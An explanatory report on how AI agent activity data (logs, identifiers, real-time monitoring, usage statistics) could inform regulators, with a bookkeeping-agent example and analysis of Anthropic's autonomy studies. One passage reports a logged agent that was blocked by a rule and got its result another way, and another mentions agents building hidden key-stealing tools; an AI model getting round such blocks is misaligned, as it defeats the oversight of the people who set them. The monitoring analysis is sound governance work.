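# Using AI agent activity data to inform governance decisions

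## What are AI agent activity data, and who holds them?

AI agent activity data describe what AI agents do after deployment: which outside services they call, what they change there, and where a person approves, corrects or stops them. The data range in detail from a log of every step to a single percentage in a published study. Companies keep many of these records to bill customers, trace faults and catch abuse. Regulators and researchers are also interested in them because agents work with little supervision and may do something important when nobody is watching.

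### Agents, tool calls and sessions

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. A language model on its own writes text on request. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts such "copilots" with "autopilots" that act for their users. Its first example is Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 to order groceries and book flights by typing and clicking in a web browser. A tool call is one request by an agent to an outside function, such as running code, sending an email or making a payment.

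There is no settled line between AI agents and other AI systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that the EU's AI Act has no legal definition of agents, but says the Act's general definitions are broad enough to cover them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world, the longer it can pursue a goal, and the less a person spells out the steps.

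*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses a definition chosen for measurement: an agent is any AI system equipped with tools that let it act. For customers' agents, the unit of analysis is the single tool call. This unit is workable, but it gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that edits files two hundred times in an afternoon counts for more than one that makes a single large payment, and Anthropic warns that its sample over-represents work that takes many tool calls.

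A session is all the steps an agent takes on one task, linked together, but some studies define it differently, so readers have to check the definition before comparing numbers. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected the public records of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It calls each run of the agent a session, so a task can have several, and it counted 635,886 sessions for 363,624 tasks. It notes that other studies use "session" for the whole conversation, which corresponds to its "task". For the same activity, counting each run as a session therefore gives about 1.75 times as many sessions as counting each conversation as one.

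### The companies behind one agent

Suppose a small furniture maker subscribes to a bookkeeping agent. The furniture maker is the user organisation. The agent operator is the software company that runs the agent and offers it to customers. The developer is the company that built the model or the agent, and each may have a different developer. Tool providers, such as the bank, run the services that the agent reaches through tool calls, and a compute provider owns the hardware. One company can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, its own coding agent. Separate companies can also fill them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the model's provider and the agent's provider may be different legal entities with different obligations, and that the organisation using the agent may be a third.

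The word "deployer" has two conflicting meanings. Chan and colleagues use it for the entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users, which in the example is the software company. The EU AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, uses it for a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal and non-professional purposes, which in the example is the furniture maker. The Act would normally call the software company a "provider", and its term "operator" includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A sentence such as "deployers should keep logs" therefore puts the duty on the software company under the first definition and on the furniture maker under the second. The terms "agent operator" and "user organisation" avoid this confusion.

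### One invoice, step by step

The furniture maker's bookkeeper now asks the agent to pay a timber supplier. The agent reads the invoice, checks the bank details against those on the supplier's website, gets approval and pays. Each step leaves records in more than one place.

| Step | Record available to the agent operator | Record available to others |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper gives the instruction | The instruction, the customer's account, the time, the agent's standing instructions | Model developer: the same text, inside a request from the agent operator's account |
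| The agent opens the invoice in the company mailbox | The tool call and the invoice text that came back | Mail host: an authorised program opened a message |
| The agent checks the supplier's website | The address it requested and the page that came back | Website owner: a page request, with a time and a network address |
| The agent finds that the details match, and the bookkeeper approves | The model's output, any written reasoning, the approval | Model developer: the output, and the approval only if the agent sends it back to the model |
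| The agent orders the payment | The tool call with payee and amount, and the bank's reply | Bank: the order, the account, and whether the money left |
| Throughout | Its own running costs and errors | Compute provider: hardware hours, power use, network traffic |

The agent operator, the company that runs the agent, has by far the widest view, and Chan and colleagues base their proposals on this. They note that the operator generally has access to all of the agent's outputs and in principle to all its inputs, though it may choose not to collect them out of respect for users' privacy. A tool provider sees only what reaches its own service. The bank, for example, has no record of the agent's visit to the supplier's website, so it cannot tell whether the agent checked a payment carefully or not at all.

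A company sees less of an agent's activity when it supplies only the model. Anthropic sells access to its models through an API, which customers' software uses to send requests, and it reports that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into a session. It can analyse a single tool call together with the instructions and conversation that came with it, but it cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place, or whether a person later reviews the result. In Claude Code, where Anthropic is also the agent operator, it can follow the work from start to finish. A model developer's statistics on customers' agents are therefore a different kind of evidence from its statistics on its own product, even when both appear in the same study.

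*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap from the side of the service that an agent acts on. That service can see the agent's actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, but none of this identifies the model vendor, the session or the customer account behind the agent. The vendor has records tied to accounts but sees nothing outside its own API. In their model of the problem, Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor keeps the input, output, time, session identifier and account of each request for a limited period. The assumption about session identifiers is doubtful, given what Anthropic reports about its own API.

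Among the holders of agent activity data, compute providers see the least content. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviewed what these companies record, partly through interviews with six of them. They hold customers' names and billing details, the hardware each customer rents and for how many hours, and commonly power and network figures. By design, they typically cannot retain or inspect a customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use the records they do hold to distinguish large-scale training of a model from large-scale use of one, and to estimate the computation involved. They focus on the very largest customers. A provider could not tell that a rented server was running a bookkeeping agent, or see the invoices the agent handled.

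### Three ways to make agents visible

Chan and colleagues sort the possible measures into agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They present these as options that need more study and do not call for immediate adoption.

An agent identifier is a marker that tells other parties that an agent is acting, or which agent it is. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry the marker, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. The marker could be a watermark on an image or a line of text at the start of a request to a bank. Chan's blog summary of the paper *Visibility into AI Agents*, published under the same title, gives the example of an agent operator that sends a bank a unique ID with a transaction, perhaps with a note that the agent meets certain security standards. The bank could then take extra precautions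 or refuse the transaction. Regulators could add up such markers to estimate how much agents do in a given sector. The paper also describes an "agent card" attached to the identifier, which lists information such as test results, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it.

EU guidance now includes a simple form of identifier. *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that if an agent can interact with people, its provider must design it to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. This would apply to the bookkeeping agent if it wrote to the timber supplier about a wrong account number. A disclosure to a human reader still falls short of the unique ID in the bank example, which one company's software could match against another's records.

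Real-time monitoring is automated checking of agent activity as it happens. The agent operator might hold any payment above a set amount until the bookkeeper confirms it, much as banks suspend a card when they suspect fraud. This monitoring does not require a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging service, which can delete a harmful message without anyone keeping the chat. At the time of their paper, some cloud companies already offered business customers language models without logging, on condition that automated abuse checks stayed on, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

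A real-time check must decide immediately, so it works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on using a certain tool or leaking sensitive data. It is poor at detecting harm that is visible only across many agents. If a fraudster sent the same false invoice to three hundred small firms, each payment could fall under its limit and pass the check, and only someone who could see the payments together could spot the pattern. If the monitor stores nothing, investigators also have no record to examine afterwards.

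### How much a log contains

An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, kept for later analysis. Chan and colleagues treat the level of detail as a central design choice. An agent operator could record only brief summaries, or a sample of them, while a regulator could require a record of everything an agent does, especially in high-risk settings. More detailed logs are more useful, but they cost more to store and analyse and reveal more about the people the agent serves.

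Existing logs vary widely along this range. One of the fullest comes from a research tool for auditing agents, described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026). The tool saves the agent's standing instructions, the complete text sent to the model before each step, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory and files. Researchers can look up what information the agent had when it acted. The experiment ran in a temporary workspace, with no customer secrets to protect.

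*GH-AWTrace* (2026), a collection of logs from automated workflows on GitHub, includes some much less complete records. In one, an agent tries to publish a summary, is blocked because a rule forbids the command, and succeeds with another approach. The log contains the messages and tool calls but not the full instructions, so a reader can follow the workaround but cannot tell whether the agent's instructions allowed it.

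In the GitHub records of Richards and colleagues, logs of everyday work contain details that the visible result lacks. A coding agent ends its work with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's owners can accept or decline. The pull request contains the change and the discussion about it, but only the log shows which files the agent read, which commands it ran, and what it did when a test failed. The logs hold 28.5 million tool calls, about 46 per logged session, each with its arguments and result. But the model's name is missing for a quarter of the sessions, and custom instruction files are often absent from the session record. The platform made these logs public because the projects were public. No comparable logs exist for the furniture maker's invoices outside the companies involved.

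Engineers have begun to agree on a common format for recording agent activity. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes how the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, turn each agent run, model call and tool call into a "span", or timed step. Each agent in that paper's system writes its own log, so anyone who wants to follow one request across several agents has to join their logs first. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes records of model and tool calls from records of messages and handovers between agents. If the bookkeeping agent gave the website check to a second agent, a log of only model and tool calls could omit the handover.

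A list of timed steps also doesn't show whether the agent had permission for what it did. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each entry record the action's purpose, the authority behind it, its inputs and outputs with sensitive fields blacked out, and whether someone approved it. For the invoice, the bookkeeper's request, the spending limit in force that day and the approval would be stored with the payment. According to the same paper, the most expensive part is the chain of links from each action back to the information it was based on, which someone would need to find out why the agent trusted a forged web page.

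*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes different views of the same record for people with different needs. The user would see the important steps, the developer detailed errors, and an auditor versions and permissions. An affected outsider would see only the action that concerns them, the reason given for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy. The timber supplier, left unpaid by mistake, could learn what happened to its own invoice but not about the furniture maker's other debts.

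Most of this applies only when there is an agent operator. If a person runs an agent on their own hardware, there is no operator, so any record depends on that person or on the tool and compute providers.

### Why tests before release cannot replace these data

Developers test models and agents before release. Unlike records of past activity, these tests can stop a fault before it reaches anyone. The case for activity data is that agents can change after release. Chan and colleagues list three changes that testing before release does not account for: users or agent operators may train the model further, connect it to new tools, or arrange the calls to it so that it pursues goals more effectively. Two agents built on the same system can also end up with different tools, and their instructions can make them behave differently.

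Suppose the developer tested the bookkeeping agent thoroughly with sample invoices and an imitation bank. The furniture maker then connects its real bank account, adds a standing instruction never to pay late, and raises the limit for payments without approval from €500 to €5,000. It also installs an MCP server (a small program that offers tools to agents through a common open standard, the Model Context Protocol) so that the agent can order timber. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent buy goods and pay for them with no person involved, and the developer never tested it with this setup.

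To some extent, developers should test more combinations. But customers choose the combinations, often after testing ends, and a developer that sees only separate requests may never learn what they chose. Tests without real users also can't measure how people's use of an agent changes with experience. Anthropic found, for example, that people let its coding agent run with fewer approvals as they gained experience with it.

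Some agents are never released publicly. Chan and colleagues count an agent as deployed when it is in use, even if only inside the organisation that built it. They suggest that visibility into this internal use may matter particularly when the organisation is a bank or cloud company that many others depend on.

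## What would regulators need to know, and for which decisions?

How much agent activity data a regulator needs depends on the decision it has to make. A national total of payments made by agents may be enough to decide whether payment agents deserve attention. An investigator trying to find out why one agent paid a forged invoice needs the log of that session and probably the bank's record too. A regulator that asks agent operators for all their data collects far more about people than it needs to decide whether payment agents deserve attention, and it still won't have the bank's record.

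Chan and colleagues propose that an authority should get the minimum data it needs for a legitimate purpose, and that access can vary in how detailed the data are and how many records the authority sees. Aggregated data are summary statistics, such as the number of payments agents made in a month. De-identified data are individual records without the details that point to a person, and identifiable data keep those details. An authority might see all the records, only those that match an approved search, or only specific records that it has given a compelling reason to see.

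### Five decisions and their data

The timings here are rough, and a regulator would adjust them to the sector.

| Decision | Question | Least data that could answer it | Level of detail | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing priorities | Where do agents do the most work, or the work with the most at stake? | Total use by sector and type of action | Aggregated | Every few months |
| Writing a rule or threshold | Which actions, above what size, cause enough harm to justify a duty? | Sizes and outcomes of actions at several companies, including near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) | De-identified, or aggregated in narrow bands | Months |
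| Supervising a firm | Does this company keep its agents within the rules? | Its rates of errors, human approvals and blocked actions, plus a sample of logs | Company named, customers de-identified | Monthly or quarterly |
| Investigating an incident | What happened, and who could have prevented it? | Full logs of the sessions involved, plus records from the services the agent used | Identifiable | Hours to secure the records, weeks to study them |
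| Checking whether a rule works | Did harm fall because of the rule? | The same rate of harm before and after, ideally with a comparison group | Aggregated | A year or more, starting before the rule does |

Setting priorities requires the least information of the decisions regulators make. Rough figures are enough, because a mistake means some months spent studying the wrong sector. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists data that governments could start requesting from AI companies, including the total volume of model use, its split by industry and region, and the purpose of requests, such as screening CVs. It also gives drawbacks: a breakdown by industry can show competitors where the gaps in the market are, and a survey may be enough to measure the number of users. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein,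 2026), a study of publicly listed agent tools, makes a similar point about sources: public listings and company websites suit early scanning, while surveys and interviews with regulated firms suit later, detailed analysis.

To set a threshold for an agent's actions, a regulator needs a breakdown of those actions as well as a total. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest rules for platforms with at least 45 million active users in the EU, so one figure per company determines who is covered. But the number of users is a poor guide to the damage a bookkeeping agent can do. Suppose a regulator wants a person to approve every payment above a certain amount. It can't choose that amount from an average payment of €400, because it needs to know where mistakes cluster and how many payments bookkeepers would have to approve under each possible limit. The number of payments and mistakes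 in each size band would show both.

A supervisor has to know which company it is looking at, but usually doesn't need the names of that company's customers. For example, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority monitors the uptime of payment providers' systems, and Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly ask AI companies to report their minutes of downtime per month. Some decisions do require names. Chan and colleagues note that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying details on traders above a set size because it has to add up each trader's positions across different accounts and brokers. A regulator enforcing a cap on what one person's agents may spend in a day would face the same difficulty if that person used more than one operator.

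In an investigation, records need to be preserved quickly, though analyzing them can take weeks. If an operator keeps logs for only 72 hours, a request made on the fourth day after an incident is too late, whatever the regulator's legal powers. Chan and colleagues suggest that investigators should have to show a compelling need for identifiable records or get approval from an independent adjudicator. Neither requirement has to delay preservation if the operator can freeze the records first and hand them over after the approval.

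Regulators need to plan how they will check a rule before it takes effect, because nobody can go back and measure the earlier period. If the regulator only starts counting errors in January, when the approval rule starts, it has nothing to compare them with. Reports may even rise at first because companies are looking harder for errors. Payments just below the limit could serve as a comparison group. If errors fall by half both above and below the limit, better agents are a more likely explanation than the rule.

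### Questions that need long records or many companies

Some harms take years to appear. Chan and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is to continually hire the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It reads CVs, interviews candidates, makes the final choice and later analyses how the new staff perform. If it is biased against some applicants, its performance data may never reveal this, since it only assesses people it chose. An inspector with last month's log would find a few rejections that each look reasonable. The paper concludes that logs may have to be kept for longer than the agent is in use. The company might also replace the agent with another that has the same instructions and memory, and an investigator would then have to read the two sets of logs as one continuous record.

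Keeping complete hiring logs for ten years would be hard to reconcile with the principle of collecting the minimum. An operator could instead delete the logs and keep yearly totals, for example of applicants and hires by age and sex. But regulators could then answer only the questions that someone thought of in advance. If the agent turns out to penalise people who took time off to care for a relative, totals by age and sex may not show it, and the operator will have deleted the logs needed to check.

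Other harms are spread across companies. Stein and colleagues give the example of a few AI systems that screen CVs for many employers. Each employer sees only its own rejections, so a regulator would need records from all of them to show that the same system rejected the same person everywhere. Assessing overreliance, another risk that Chan and colleagues discuss, also requires data from many organisations, but in much less detail. To learn how many hospitals depend on one agent for booking operations, a health ministry needs only a list of hospitals and their suppliers, not activity logs. Judging whether the hospitals are right to depend on the agent is harder and also requires error rates.

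Interactions among agents may be invisible in any one company's data. Chan and colleagues point to the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs entered a destabilising feedback loop. They also consider agents that set prices and learn to keep them high together. Each seller's log could look like ordinary pricing, so they suggest correlation between price movements as a possible warning sign. Correlation is weak evidence by itself, because if timber prices rise, furniture makers' agents will raise their prices in the same week even without colluding. A competition authority would need cost data, or the messages between the agents, before accusing anyone of collusion.

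To investigate misuse, enforcers need records that identify the person behind the agent. A careful criminal can make this difficult by assembling an agent from several companies' systems, so that no single company has enough information to notice anything wrong. An agent can also start sub-agents to do parts of its task. Anyone who wants to stop a harmful agent may have to stop its sub-agents too, but Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for determining when an agent has created one were lacking. At the least, logs would have to record which agent started each sub-agent.

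### Why incident counts mislead

Regulators can calculate an incident rate only if they know the total activity in which the incidents happened. Suppose the operator of bookkeeping agent A reports 40 payments to a wrong account in one year, and the operator of bookkeeping agent B reports 10. If A made 2 million payments that year and B made 100,000, A's error rate was 20 per million payments and B's was 100 per million. A payment by B was therefore five times as likely to go to a wrong account, even though A made four times as many errors.

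Growth in payments distorts trends in error counts in the same way. If A's errors double to 80 the next year while its payments rise to 8 million, a newspaper could truthfully report that errors had doubled, even though the error rate had halved to 10 per million.

The comparison also depends on the denominator. If a person approved 1.9 million of A's 2 million payments in its first year, and all 40 errors were among the other 100,000, then A made 400 errors per million unsupervised payments. If B's payments were all unsupervised, B is now the safer choice for a company that wants to run its agent without supervision. Rates per session are even harder to compare because studies count sessions differently.

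An incident rate is unreliable if incidents are miscounted, even if usage is measured accurately. Stein and colleagues warn that a duty to report misuse may encourage companies to detect less of it, so the operator with the lowest rate may be the one that looks least carefully. Linking incident data to usage data is still central to their proposal. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which monitors a drug's effects across the population, connects these to the observations of individual doctors, and can then add a warning label or, in the extreme case, take the drug off the market.

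A regulator can investigate a single serious accident without any denominator. It needs one to compare products, follow a trend or judge a rule.

### A financial supervisor's case

Financial supervision is a useful test because payments are easy to count and banks already report to an authority. Stein, whose monitoring of agent tools forms part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, proposes four things to track:

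- agents' share of all transactions
- their concentration in particular market segments or periods of time
- patterns of correlation
- early signs of stress in payment systems, or of market instability, that agents have caused

The proposal does not specify what a supervisor should do when one of these rises, so the responses in the following example are only possibilities. All the figures in the example are invented.

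Suppose businesses in a country make 10 million payments a day, and banks report that agents ordered 400,000 of them, or 4 per cent, up from 1 per cent a year earlier. The supervisor needs only totals from each bank to learn this. The rise could lead it to ask the largest banks for a finer breakdown and to interview the operators of the most common agents. It would hardly justify restrictions, since a useful product gaining customers would show the same growth. The true share may also be higher, because an agent that logs in to a bank's website with its owner's password can look much like the owner. Stein notes that agents in environments built for people may be hard to distinguish from human users.

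The finer breakdown shows that agents make 35 per cent of the payments in the hour after midnight, compared with an average of 4 per cent, because many have instructions to settle bills on the day they fall due. If a faulty update made a popular agent pay everything twice, most of the damage would occur in that hour. The supervisor could ask the payment system to test how it would cope, or ask agent operators to spread their payments over the night. Hourly totals are detailed enough to support either request.

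Correlation concerns whether agents change their behaviour together. Thousands of payments made at midnight may be unrelated except for the date on the invoices. But suppose a false rumour about a bank leads 20,000 agents, built on the same model, to move €5,000 each to another bank within an hour. The bank loses €100 million in deposits before most of the owners have read the news. Stein mentions the possibility of such "agent bank runs", but also says that structural risks of this type are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised. To look for early signs, the supervisor would need the times and amounts of individual transfers from many banks, with the account holders de-identified. It would also want to know which model each agent used, which a bank can't normally see. Since people also withdraw money on rumours, the supervisor would have to compare agents with human customers on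 the same day. If agents did move together more than people, it could ask developers to test how many copies of a model react to the same false story, or ask operators to have owners confirm unusual withdrawals.

Signs of stress, such as a growing queue of unprocessed payments or a sudden fall in one bank's cash, need attention within minutes or hours. They could justify the strongest responses, including a temporary cap on payments by agents. Stein suggests elsewhere in the paper that regulators could require human authentication for consequential actions such as large transfers, and a supervisor might impose this requirement in an emergency. The difficulty is telling whether agents caused the stress. A queue might also come from a broken server, in which case a cap would leave suppliers unpaid without shortening the queue. The supervisor can tell the difference in time only if banks were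 marking agents' payments before the trouble started.

The thresholds for all four indicators are unknown. Stein asks what concentration of agent transfers would make a chain of failures possible, and leaves the answer to future risk models for each sector. A 4 per cent share could be harmless if the agents act independently, while a 1 per cent share could be serious if all of it can leave one bank in an hour. Until better models exist, provisional thresholds seem defensible for responses that impose little burden, such as a request for more data, but much less so for limits on payments.

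### Information from before release under the EU AI Act

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU AI Act is poorly suited to continuing supervision because it relies largely on reporting before a system reaches the market. A provider's report that is accurate when filed can still miss the most important effects, as can tests before release, because an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings change afterwards. Providers do have to update their risk assessments and technical documentation, but Gardhouse and colleagues say periodic reports are generally enough to meet this requirement, and these may not let a regulator monitor agents effectively. They favour ongoing visibility into how agents behave in practice.

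The Act does go well beyond advance paperwork, and the same article describes many of its provisions for the period after release. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents. User organisations must monitor the high-risk systems they use and suspend them when certain risks arise. National authorities can demand documentation and datasets, inspect premises without notice and, under some conditions, obtain source code. Whistleblowers, members of the public and a scientific panel can alert them to problems. Stein and colleagues add that Article 72 already requires some reporting of metrics after release.

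How far it answers the criticism depends on the decision. Authorities have broad powers to investigate an incident, but it may go unreported because the duty to report depends on someone being able to establish a causal link to the AI system or model. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, the model, a third-party tool and the customer's settings may each have contributed, and different companies hold the relevant records. The makers of such tools often count as neither system providers nor model providers under the Act. Providers of AI systems must also investigate serious incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement that they report the result. The code of practice for general-purpose models sets out more structured reporting for providers of the most advanced models.

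The powers to inspect and to demand documents are useful once an authority has picked a firm to examine, but they produce no regular data to help it pick. The information gap is widest when authorities choose priorities or check whether a rule works. Incident reports give the number of incidents but not the amount of use needed to calculate a rate, and the EU database of high-risk systems lists products without measuring their use. These provisions would not give a financial supervisor the four indicators. The criticism is therefore right about the information authorities routinely receive, but too strong if it means they cannot learn about an agent after its release.

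Two further limits of the Act support Gardhouse and colleagues' view. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents fall outside that class. The bookkeeping agent is probably one of them, since the Act does not list paying a company's suppliers as a high-risk use. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so no one can yet observe how much information they produce.

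## What does a developer's own usage data show?

Developers already hold some of the routine information that authorities lack, and a few publish summaries of it. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic examined how much people let agents do on their own and how risky the agents' actions were. It used two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the public API. The other comes from complete Claude Code sessions and includes samples of 500,000 finished turns and 500,000 interruptions. A turn starts when the agent begins work on an instruction and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

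The API sample covers thousands of customers in many lines of business, but it records isolated actions, so it can't show how long an agent ran alone. The Claude Code sessions can, but they come from one product, which people overwhelmingly use to write software. The findings on working time, approvals and interruptions therefore mostly describe people doing programming work, while those on risk and safeguards describe a much wider population about which Anthropic knows less. A claim that combines the two, such as "people approve less, but most of what agents do is harmless", doesn't describe any actual group of users.

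### How Claude scored the tool calls

Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so the company had Claude classify the API calls. Claude read each call together with the agent's standing instructions and the conversation so far, then scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would cause no harm if it went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

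The scale has no fixed criteria for each level. Anthropic left the scoring to Claude's general judgment so that it could account for things nobody had anticipated, and says the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting individually. A regulator could learn from them that fetching patients' medical records (average risk 4.4) ranks above sending meeting reminders (1.7), but could not write a rule that applies "above risk 5" because that level has no set definition.

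Some scores look odd at first. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk. The riskiest cluster in the published examples scored 6.0 for risk and consisted of agents building hidden ways to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests.

Averages also hide rare dangerous actions. If a cluster held 99 small payments with a risk score of 2 and one very large payment with a score of 9, its average score would be 2.07. A dangerous use by only a few customers might not appear at all, because Anthropic leaves out clusters below its aggregation minimums.

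### Which figures are upper bounds

Anthropic reports that 80 per cent of the API calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls. About 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

When staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, its "no human involvement" labels were nearly always correct, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a person when there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words without a person being in charge, for example when an agent is moderating someone's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. It gives this warning with its estimates that a person was involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks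 and 67 per cent on the most complex.

A separate note describes the 80 per cent figure as an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight. This is a little confusing, because the main text defines it as the share of calls with any safeguard, which includes calls by an unsupervised agent that can open only one folder. The 73 per cent figure measures human involvement directly, so the same error should inflate it too. If Claude wrongly saw human involvement in one in ten of those calls, the true share would be about 66 per cent.

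Even the upper bound covers only oversight that is visible in the request. The true figure could be higher if, for instance, a customer's staff review every refund the next morning.

The study gives no upper or lower bound for the 0.8 per cent, and even a low rate of labelling errors can distort a share this small. If one in every hundred calls that Claude labelled reversible were actually irreversible, the true figure would be 1.8 per cent, more than double. Even 0.8 per cent is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

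### A hundred coding tasks and a hundred refunds

Sampling individual tool calls affects all of these percentages. Suppose customers' agents complete 100 coding tasks with 200 calls each, and 100 refund tasks with two calls each, one to look up the order and one to send the money. That makes 20,000 coding calls and 200 refund calls. Coding makes up half of the tasks but 99 per cent of the calls, so a random sample of 1,000 calls would contain about ten from refunds.

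If a programmer supervised every coding task and nobody supervised the refunds, a study of tool calls would find human involvement in 99 per cent of them, even though half of the tasks ran unsupervised. If the refund payments were the only irreversible actions, irreversible actions would make up 0.5 per cent of calls, even though half of the tasks ended in one. Figures as reassuring as Anthropic's are therefore consistent with a large number of unsupervised tasks that end in an irreversible action, although they don't show that this is happening.

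Real sessions do vary this much in length. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study of 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The median session had 13 tool calls, but the mean was 43.6, because a small number of sessions were very long. Those few sessions would dominate any sample drawn by call. Anthropic can't correct for this by giving less weight to calls from long sessions, because it can't reliably tell which API calls belong to the same session.

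Software engineering's share of agents, customers or tasks may therefore differ from its share of API tool calls, which is nearly half. Counts from other products and in other units give quite different results. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reports Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million sessions of Cowork, its agent for office work, from May 2026. Software development made up 8.7 per cent of the sessions, and business processes such as compiling status reports and reconciling spreadsheets made up 33.4 per cent. Developers tend to use Claude Code for programming, so the lower share for software development reflects the product as well as the unit.

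Stein cites two further sources. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, programming accounted for 58 per cent of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The second source, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), is a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use. Stein reports 69 answers about the fields in which agents are used, of which 48 per cent named technology and 44 per cent named finance and banking. A survey can be done without any company's logs, and it counts a bank's agent once, however many calls the agent makes. But 69 volunteers are too few to establish how agents are spread across the economy.

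### Longer turns and fewer approvals

Most Claude Code turns are short, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout the period. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

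Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the length of the longest turns grew smoothly and did not jump with each new model. The other is an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns lasted 45 minutes, but that is the agent's working time. An agent could do five hours of human work in 45 minutes, in which case there would be no gap. Anthropic says that the two measures aren't directly comparable, which makes its conclusion weaker than the phrase "deployment overhang" suggests.

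The approval data are more useful to a regulator. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking permission (full auto-approval) in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. By default, users approve each action manually, so some of the rise may come from people discovering the auto-approval setting.

Some of the trend may also come from which users remain at the far end of the curve. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. Casual users are missing from that group, so the curve partly reflects the difference between casual and very heavy users, as well as people becoming more trusting.

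Interruptions rose too, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step in advance to watching and intervening when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run uninterrupted.

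Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic considers this a form of oversight, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### What later usage studies add

How long an agent runs is a poor measure of how much it decides. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tried to measure decisions directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

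Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, with 12 in sessions that Claude rated as expert and 5 in those it rated as novice. The people who seemed to know the task best delegated the most per instruction, so long stretches of unsupervised work are not by themselves a sign of careless users. But Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people worded their requests, and precise requests may lead to longer chains of work regardless of the writer's expertise.

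Anthropic compared some of these classifications with telemetry, the records that the software makes automatically. Telemetry showed code changes in more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. No such record exists for who made a decision, so that classification could not be checked in the same way. The measure of success has a similar weakness. It required hard evidence, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation. Managers did slightly better than software engineers by this measure, but Anthropic notes that they may simply be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

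The study also excludes non-interactive use, in which programs start the agent and no person is typing. Anthropic says this use makes up a substantial share of activity, and a regulator would probably want to know about it first.

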